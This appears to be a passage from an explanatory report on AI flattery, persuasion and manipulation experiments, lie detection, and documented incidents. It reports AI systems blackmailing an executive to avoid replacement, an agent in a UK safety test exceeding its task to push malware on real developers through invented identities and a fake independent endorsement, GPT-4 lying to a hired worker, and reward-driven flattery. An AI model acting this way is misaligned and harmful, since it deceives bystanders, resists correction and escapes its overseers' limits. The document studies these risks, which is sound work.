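If 20 per cent of answers agreed at first and their average weight is twice that of the corrections, the share that agree rises to a third. The share rises whenever agreeing answers have a greater average weight than corrections, unless the model always or never agreed to begin with. Under strong training, a few flattering answers with very high scores can give agreeing answers the greater average weight even if corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues often found in experiments that the scoring favoured agreement, and this shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

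The bias in people's ratings is smaller than this research might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings and separated justified agreement with the user from agreement with a mistaken or doubtful claim. In the collection with the strongest bias, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent. In the collection with the weakest bias, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

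The preference for flattery also seems to depend on the raters and their instructions. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, volunteers on a public site for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Raters in a dataset designed to represent people from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. These results make it harder to blame flattery on a general human weakness for it, although a small bias in the wrong cases could still grow in the way Shapira and colleagues describe.

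Developers also use AIs to score answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour flattery. A small model trained with scoring instructions that emphasised these values wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played them down. Scoring instructions that favour supportive answers can therefore teach a model some flattery even when no human rater has asked for it.

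The largest effect came from giving models a profile of the user just before the question, which raised the rate at which they wrongly agreed with the user by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. AISI had found that personal details add very little to an AI's persuasiveness. The two results are consistent if personal details make a model more likely to agree with a user but not much better at changing the user's views.

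Flattery doesn't necessarily help an AI gain power, because a flatterer tells the operator what she wants to hear, and she may want to hear that the shutdown is a good idea. Flattery becomes more dangerous when developers reward an AI for getting its own plans approved. Suppose they trained the network AI on its approval rate and let it choose its tests. It would earn more reward by choosing tests that many unsafe plans passed, up to the point where the operator stopped trusting those tests. Training could therefore push the AI towards the 3/7 test without anyone intending it. Nobody has run this experiment, but that outcome would require only the kind of pressure that produced the question about the weather in New York.

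### Why a lie might be easier to detect

The AI lies when it tells the administrator that the hospital job is still running. If it keeps track of the job, something in its network probably represents the fact that the job has finished. A detector that could read that representation might notice that it conflicts with the AI's statement. The third condition in Ward's definition concerns the same conflict, because the AI wants the administrator to believe something it doesn't believe itself.

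When the AI truthfully reminds the operator that her last shutdown went wrong, what it says can match what it represents as true. The same goes for reporting the result of the network test and forecasting that all four administrators will agree. In the booking experiment, a detector might have caught the mismatch when the chatbot claimed success after the tool had reported an error, but it would have found no mismatch in a sincere remark about bad weather.

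A detector that only checked statements would also miss some deception. For example, an AI could fake a heavy load on the activity monitor without stating anything. It may still represent both that the job has finished and that the administrator will think it hasn't, so a detector that looked for expected false beliefs might catch it. If the AI is only trying to make her feel guilty, she may not form any false belief, and the AI may not expect her to, so that detector might have nothing to find.

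Even when a model lies, its words may not conflict with its internal representations. The model that learned to make excuses for harmful advice may have come to represent the convenient answer as the true one. A detector that looked for such a conflict would then find none, just as with an honest mistake.

Manipulation by true statements could leave other traces, such as an internal representation of a plan to make the administrator feel guilty. But Carroll and colleagues warn that AIs may not divide the world into beliefs, moods and preferences as people do, so a plan to influence someone might not be recognizable as one. An AI may also manipulate out of a habit it learned from ratings, without planning to.

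Researchers could instead compare what a system tells different people. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbot two nearly identical users, one of whom seemed easier to influence, and it gave them very different advice. A developer could similarly tell copies of an AI that the administrator's last shutdown had gone well, or that she didn't mind having got it wrong, and see whether they still mentioned that shutdown. But the developer would first have to guess that mentioning it would sway her, and the AI might know her better than the developer does.

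## What experiments show about how persuasive AI is

Researchers have measured how persuasive AI is in experiments with well over 100,000 participants. In most of these experiments, people state an opinion, chat with an AI for a few minutes and state the opinion again. The researchers compare them with a randomly chosen group who had no persuasive conversation.

### AI against expert persuaders

AIs faced their strongest human opponents in four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The experiments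 ended in May 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

The first human persuaders were 132 members of the public, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth. To find more talented amateurs, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants and took 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues everyone would argue about and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best debaters could win £1,000, and each conversation earned a bonus based on how they did relative to the AI. Finally, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm took part at £140 an hour. A typical canvasser had already held about 10,000 such conversations.

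| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AIs moved people by about 13 points on average. (The figures in the coached debaters' row add up to slightly more because that row compares them only with the AIs in their own experiment.) Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's persuasiveness separately in the first two experiments, in case the averages hid someone exceptional. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, was 4 points below the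 AIs' average.

Forty-three debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness improved by about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

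The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Eighteen canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, tried to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. People gave 6.6 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. The experiment measured real behaviour, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from breaking a security rule.

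Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. An AI that needed its operators' lasting support would probably have to keep persuading them.

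### Why the AIs did better

The AIs' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AIs' averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some AIs roughly match the debaters' message length and reply time, those AIs did no better than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points.

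The limits cut the checkable claims an AI made in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. People's own ratings were consistent with this. They thought the limited AIs' arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, while their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

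It is less clear why making more claims persuades people. Each claim might persuade a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one that convinces a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell which of these explanations were right. The rules also slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing before the other person had replied.

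Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. So there is little sign that the AIs won by discovering a hidden weakness in the human mind, which fits Stafford's view that persuasion depends on evidence. But even when limited to short, slow messages, the AIs were about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and an operator might find that hard to resist.

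### What makes an AI more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied why some AIs persuade better than others. They compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, varying the models' size, training and instructions, and how much each model knew about the person.

Post-training, which a language model gets after it has learned to predict text, had some of the largest effects. In the most successful method, Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to teach a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The AI then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. They found that this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for two freely available models.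 The smaller of the two, which could run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9 and became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

This is a modest version of the practice that might make a superintelligence very persuasive, and it worked with data that a well-funded company could collect in a few months. But training the same two models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made almost no difference, and choosing among replies added only 0.6 points on average for commercial models that had already had a lot of post-training.

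The instructions also mattered. AIs moved people by 8.3 points when the researchers simply told them to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to focus on facts and evidence. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (which relies on asking about people's experiences and listening to the answers) have a good reputation among human campaigners, but both did worse than the simple instruction.

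AISI reported that personal information added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, but other researchers have found larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 900-person experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had personal details about the people it was trying to persuade. Its odds of success were 81 per cent higher than those of a human without such details. But the persuader and the information both differed, so the comparison can't show how much the details contributed.

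Researchers also disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message nor making it interactive was clearly better than sending everyone the same text. In the much larger British study, a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

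The changes that made AIs more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Overall, fact-checking rated 81 per cent of their claims as accurate. But for one version of GPT-4o, instructions to concentrate on facts lowered the figure from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or about 26 for people who had disagreed at the start, and about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate.

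The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large model to use invented information, it became no more persuasive. But this is a weak test of whether lying helps, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that an AI pushed to produce many facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker material.

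### Whether larger models persuade better

An experiment in 2024 suggested that persuasiveness doesn't grow quickly with a model's size, which weakens one reason to expect superhuman persuaders soon. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave 25,982 Americans either no message or a short political message written by a person or by one of 24 models. A model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were among the best models at the time and probably dozens of times larger. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

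The best-fitting curve for these results implied that a model ten times larger again would gain less than 1 point. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote clearly, kept to the subject and argued for the correct side. The best models already did all of this every time, so there was little left to gain.

Later experiments partly revise these findings. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive in conversation. Returns still diminish, because each further gain of that size requires ten times as much computing power as the last. Among commercial models, they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing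 power.

Newer models seem to be more persuasive than older ones. Tadepalli cites a 2025 analysis that pooled seven earlier studies and found AIs and people about equally persuasive on average. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments that tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In the first, talking to an AI raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. A similar experiment with an older model had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Some of the AI's advantage over the video may come from length, because a seven-turn conversation takes longer than a video of a minute or less.

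Chen and colleagues also found that the instruction to concentrate on information made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. On this evidence, a developer would gain more by training a model to persuade than by making it larger. Training methods are still changing, so the diminishing returns to size give little assurance that persuasiveness will level off. They also don't show that it will reach the level Hinton imagines, because no experiment has included a system far more intelligent than people.

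### What happened when an AI had instructions to manipulate

The AIs in these experiments were told to persuade, which may or may not involve manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They work at Google DeepMind and studied the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

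Some participants considered a public policy, some divided imaginary savings between a steady fund and a risky one, and some chose between two invented health supplements. In one condition, the researchers gave the AI a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards the risky fund, and told it to use manipulative cues. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive people or make things up. In the control condition, people turned over cards with short arguments that also favoured one side.

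Akbulut and colleagues counted how often an AI used eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. On public policy, 30.3 per cent of the AI's replies contained at least one cue when it had instructions to use them. When it had a hidden goal but no such instructions, 8.8 per cent still did. These figures are approximate because another language model did the counting, and it classified about 95 per cent of clear examples correctly but only 57 per cent of a set chosen to be difficult.

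The cues made much less difference to what people thought. In the table below, "changed sides" covers people whose AI or cards opposed their original view. "Became surer" covers people who were neutral or already leaned towards the view their AI or cards supported, and who moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement.

| Outcome | AI with instructions to manipulate | AI with only a hidden goal | One-sided cards |
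|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: became surer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: became surer | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: became surer | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On policy, both AI conditions worked better than the cards, with no statistically significant difference between the two AI conditions. About 40 per cent of people in each AI condition were willing to sign a petition for the AI's side, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw the cards. The manipulative cues may still have helped, because the figures for changing sides are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 10. Even the AI instructed to manipulate used none of the eight cues in seven out of ten replies, so people in both AI conditions mostly read ordinary one-sided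 arguments.

In finance and health, the instructions to manipulate sometimes made a difference. They made people significantly more likely to become surer about a fund they already preferred in finance, and to switch to the other supplement in health. The AI with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at making people surer about a supplement. Akbulut and colleagues didn't count cues in these two subjects, so it is unclear whether the cues caused the differences.

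Some cues may even have backfired. In conversations about policy, people changed their views less when the AI appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it attacked other groups or made them distrust their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the AI might, for example, have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The cards are a poor standard for judging the AI. They were also one-sided, and people could not discuss them, so any difference may come from the conversation rather than from manipulation. Some cards were also stronger than others. The health cards, which looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, made 58 per cent of people surer, compared with 17 per cent for the finance cards. The AI's weak results on health therefore partly reflect better cards, although participants also found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject. A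 better test of manipulation would have included another group who talked to an AI that argued for the same conclusion and openly stated its goal.

### What this means for manipulation and deception

Whether these AIs were manipulating people depends on the definition. Akbulut and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, and their eight cues cover only part of what philosophers mean by either. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think, the AI with the hidden goal could have been manipulating people in every reply, not just 8.8 per cent of them. Bělohrad would say it was also deceiving them, despite being told not to, because it hid its goal.

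Persuading people with a large number of facts is also hard to classify. It gives them reasons and evidence, as rational persuasion does, but nobody can properly weigh 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with human experts, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. False claims were also about as closely linked as true ones to people's sense that they had learned a lot.

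Such a false claim need not be a lie, because the AI may not represent it as false. The claim can also persuade people without guilt-tripping, flattery or pressure. A developer who removed every deliberate lie and every manipulative cue might therefore leave much of an AI's persuasive power intact.

How much an AI gains by lying probably depends on what it is arguing for. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive about ordinary political issues, where either side has plenty of true things to say. But Costello and colleagues' AI was much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when it had to be accurate. An AI with a real security problem to report may not need to lie to get its internet connection. If it has no good reason to want the connection, honesty would limit it much more.

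### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments tested an AI on someone who could shut it down. The participants were mostly online volunteers who talked to a stranger for less than half an hour, with no training in resisting persuasion and no rule against agreeing. People who already knew more about an issue resisted somewhat better. The AIs' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among fairly knowledgeable people, compared with 7.0 among less knowledgeable ones. But this doesn't show how well people would resist if they knew the AI was trying to get something from them.

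The human persuaders were strangers too, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AIs may not have the same advantage over people the listener already knows and trusts. If a security manager's AI asks her for a connection and a colleague of ten years tells her to refuse, these results don't suggest that she would side with the AI. An AI that had worked with her for as long might do better, but the closest test so far, the experiment with hints about basic income, lasted only eight weeks.

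The stakes were also low. Participants risked a few pounds at most, and the charities, funds and supplements in the DeepMind experiments were fictional. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier work in which an AI's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on actions, which makes it hard to infer what an operator would do from what voters said they thought. Better evidence will be hard to get because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, researchers cannot ethically cause real harm to test whether an AI could cause it.

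Finally, the AIs were pursuing goals that the researchers had given them. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use because it examines how five models persuade people when nobody has told them to. The models relied more on emotion in conversations about mental health. People who answered similar questions on Reddit were more likely than the models to appeal to negative emotions or cite non-experts. This shows which techniques models use by default, but not that they use them to get anything for themselves. An AI that wanted to avoid being shut down might argue harder than one following a researcher's instructions, or it might hold back to avoid suspicion.

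### The gap between the laboratory and the world

Linch thinks the experiments overstate how persuasive AIs are in practice. Linch places the AIs of mid-2026 between professional persuaders and the best humans in laboratory tests, but only between the median person and the median professional in the real world, where persuasion includes building relationships, starting movements and tricking people into giving up access.

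One reason for the lower estimate is that employers don't act as if they had superhuman persuaders. Linch observes that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the same rate as other office work, but software companies adopted it very quickly once it could do much of a programmer's job. This evidence is indirect, since a sales department may have legal or commercial reasons for keeping people. Linch also expects most researchers in the field to rate current AIs as more persuasive.

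Tadepalli describes an experiment in which AIs talked to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and swayed them several times as much as typical political advertisements do. But Tadepalli finds no comparable effect outside such studies.

The gap has at least two possible explanations. One is that AIs are persuasive but seldom get anyone's attention for long enough. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is, and AISI doubts that many people would choose to have long political conversations with a chatbot. If that is the main reason, the gap offers little protection to an administrator who spends all day working with an AI. Another possible explanation is that AIs are still poor at the slower parts of persuasion, such as winning someone's confidence over months and judging when to ask for a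 favour. In that case, the administrator is safer than the laboratory results suggest, at least until AIs improve.

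## What AI systems have already done to people

The clearest case outside the laboratory of an AI trying to influence people who stood in its way happened by accident. On the morning of 28 July 2026, security staff at AISI noticed data leaving one of the institute's test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that the AI on that system had been trying to get strangers to accept malicious code.

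### The incident at the AI Security Institute

AISI tested whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 in one sustained effort.

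That agent had failed to get the data by the permitted routes, and then wrongly concluded that the test network depended on a small public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer, one of the people in charge of it, has to accept the change, so the agent needed a person's consent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that the agent "ran into humans as an obstacle" (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*).

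During UK safety tests, an AI agent researched the maintainers of a software project, opened an account under an invented name and offered its malicious code as a fix for a crash. It emailed two developers under other invented names. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the agent switched to Danish for a maintainer who spoke it.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and posted a public warning. In response, the agent altered the code to make it look harmless, said the malicious part had been left in by accident after private testing, and kept asking the maintainer to accept the change, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. "I don't think your warning is fair," it wrote, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts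 to push malware on real developers*.

The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as an ordinary user of the software who had reviewed the change and thought it would be useful. In a summary of its reasoning from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent plans to post this endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that it "reads as independent feedback". The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

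Demir didn't know that he was arguing with an AI, or that the same AI was behind both accounts. After seeing replies from both, he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code on an isolated machine, examined it with help from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found that he had been right. The maintainer refused the change and closed the request.

The second account worked like the seemingly independent sources in the story about the politician, on a smaller scale. It took the agent very little effort, and it had some effect on a technically skilled person who was already suspicious and had the right answer. He was protected because he could check the code. A security manager deciding whether a network connection is wise may have no comparable test to run.

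AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agents influenced one another more easily. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. This supports the idea that copies of an AI need only a shared document to coordinate, although here they shared help with a task, not a plan against their operators.

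### How much the test conditions explain

AISI's own choices made some of this possible. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking in the versions available to the public, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. In some runs, the agent received the wrong instructions and took them to mean that no permitted solution existed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought that models with safety training needed that instruction.

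The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that talk of AIs "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, is likewise not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

That explains the hacking better than it explains the second account. AISI had asked the agent to break into a simulated network, but the agent worked out for itself that a stranger's objection would carry less weight if another stranger disagreed with him. The faulty instructions don't fully explain it either, since AISI reports that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Still, most of the 122 runs went as intended, and AISI says it cannot estimate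 how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

Anthropic's first public statement, in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was mostly about testing and said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In October, after its own investigation, the company was blunter. Constantin reports that it called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model had failed to act as its developers intended. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

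### Whether the agent took the people to be real

AISI's most important doubt was whether Mythos 5 knew it was dealing with real people. In its reasoning, the model called them "personas", as though the exercise's designers had invented them, but at other points it seemed to recognise that it was acting in the real world. If it thought the maintainer was a character in a game, its use of false identities looks more like an allowed move in that game than like fraud.

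To find out, the institute reran the episode in simulation. A model on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the summary from just before the attack and edited it to add more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

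Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. In one case, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they admit this is hard to establish. They also relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

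The result poses a problem for Ward's formal definition of deception, which infers what a system believes from how it acts. Mythos 5 attacked whether or not its notes described the maintainer as real, so by this test it had no belief about whether he was. The false endorsement is easier to classify. The agent planned to pass off one account's message as another person's independent opinion, so it was trying to deceive whoever it thought was reading. It might be less to blame if it thought nobody real was reading, but Demir's doubts would have been the same.

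Other models behaved similarly, though usually less often. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight of them through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or fewer. These figures only roughly measure manipulation, because a model could try to deliver the code without first trying to influence anyone. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

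Anthropic's models since Mythos 5 did much better, and Constantin reports that they also began the attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the incident. But they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that somebody was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of its runs. AISI could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising a test.

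### GPT-4 and the hired worker

AISI noted that earlier deceptions documented by METR had been aimed at automated graders, not people, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a well-known older case that did involve a person, in a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 needed someone to solve one of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

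The researchers had given GPT-4 hints and carried out its actions in the browser, so the test showed little about what it could have managed alone. But GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself, and it was an ordinary lie. Three years later, Mythos 5 was using a second witness to support its lies.

### The blackmail experiments

Neither Demir nor the TaskRabbit worker could have shut anything down. Hinton's example of the engineer with the affair is closer to the situation he worries about. It comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic published in June 2025.

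Anthropic's researchers gave an AI control of the email system at an invented company and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. From the company's messages, it learned that an executive was going to wipe and replace it at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. In many runs, without anyone suggesting blackmail, the AI wrote to the executive and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe. It didn't have to lie, because both the affair and the threat were real within the story.

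The researchers ran this test on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9 per cent of runs of an adapted version. Some models used blackmail when threatened only with replacement, even by an AI with the same goal. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail rarer but did not stop it.

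The scenario was highly artificial. The researchers had deliberately left the AI few other ways to avoid replacement, and a short set of emails contained both the news that it would be replaced and the material for blackmail. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said it thought the scenario was real, and in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was probably in a test. This doesn't prove that the model's belief caused the difference, since the researchers only compared runs according to what the model happened to say, but it doesn't suggest that the model was play-acting for the testers.

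The percentages also measure how often the models made a threat, not how often a threat would succeed. The executive was fictional. A real one might have given in, confessed to his wife, or shown the message to a colleague and quickly had the AI switched off, since a threat is a good reason to do so.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had avoided blackmail completely in this test. But the scenario was famous by then, so the models may have recognised it as a test, which is also a problem with AISI's simulations. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's behaviour got worse in some cases. Avoiding blackmail is also weak evidence that a model will avoid other kinds of pressure. Mythos 5, which came out after Haiku 4.5, put pressure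 on Demir in a way that was nothing like blackmail.

### People who took a system's side

In two other cases, people worked hard to help an AI that, as far as anyone can tell, had no plan to make them do it.

In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing LaMDA, one of the company's early chatbots, for discriminatory language. He talked to it about religion and personhood, and became convinced that it was sentient. In a conversation he published in June 2022, it told him it had "a very deep fear of being turned off". Lemoine wanted Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it, and he introduced it to a lawyer. Google replied that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty of evidence that it wasn't. The company put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him that July.

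LaMDA's remark about being turned off can be explained without Hinton's subgoal of survival. Lemoine had opened that part of the conversation by telling LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. A model that has learned to continue a conversation plausibly will tend to go along with a premise like that, and LaMDA had probably learned from science fiction how a machine that fears being turned off talks. The remark still moved Lemoine, even though he was an experienced engineer who knew roughly how the system worked.

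The second case involved many more people. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older and notably warm model, from ChatGPT. Users protested at once. Some had liked how it wrote, but others described it as a friend or partner and said they were grieving. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users petitioned and protested again, but OpenAI removed the model on 13 February.

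OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on what users liked, so its character was not quite an accident, though nothing suggests that the model set out to win defenders. In April 2025 the company had withdrawn one update to the model because it flattered people too much. Williams and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues studied training on what users like, and the GPT-4o campaign suggests that such training can produce attachment as well as agreement. The campaign is also better evidence about attachment than the research on voice assistants, because these users organised, whereas the users in that research only told a researcher that they would be reluctant to switch.

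### How the cases compare

| Case | Was there a false belief? | Pressure, attachment or threat? | Was the person an operator? | Did the system pursue a goal? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the GitHub project, 2026 | The agent tried to create one, with invented identities | Pressure | No, bystanders | Yes, the task AISI had set | No, though one person wavered |
| Blackmail experiments, 2025 | None needed | Threat | Yes, but a fictional one | Yes, avoiding replacement or protecting its assigned goal | Unknown, since nobody was there to give in |
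| GPT-4 and the hired worker, 2023 | Yes, about its eyesight | Neither pressure nor threat | No | Yes, the task the testers had set | Yes, once |
| LaMDA and Lemoine, 2022 | Probably, that it was sentient | Attachment | Partly: he tested it but could not decide its future | No sign of one | He took up its cause, but Google did not |
| GPT-4o and its users, 2025–26 | In some users, perhaps | Attachment | No, customers | No sign of one | It stayed in ChatGPT for six more months |

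Only the blackmail experiments pitted an AI against someone with the authority to shut it down, and that person was fictional. The GitHub maintainer could accept or reject a piece of code but had no say over whether Mythos 5 kept running. The people at AISI did have a say, and the agent seems never to have tried to talk them out of anything. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. So we can't tell from these cases how a real operator would respond to an AI that pleaded for its survival.

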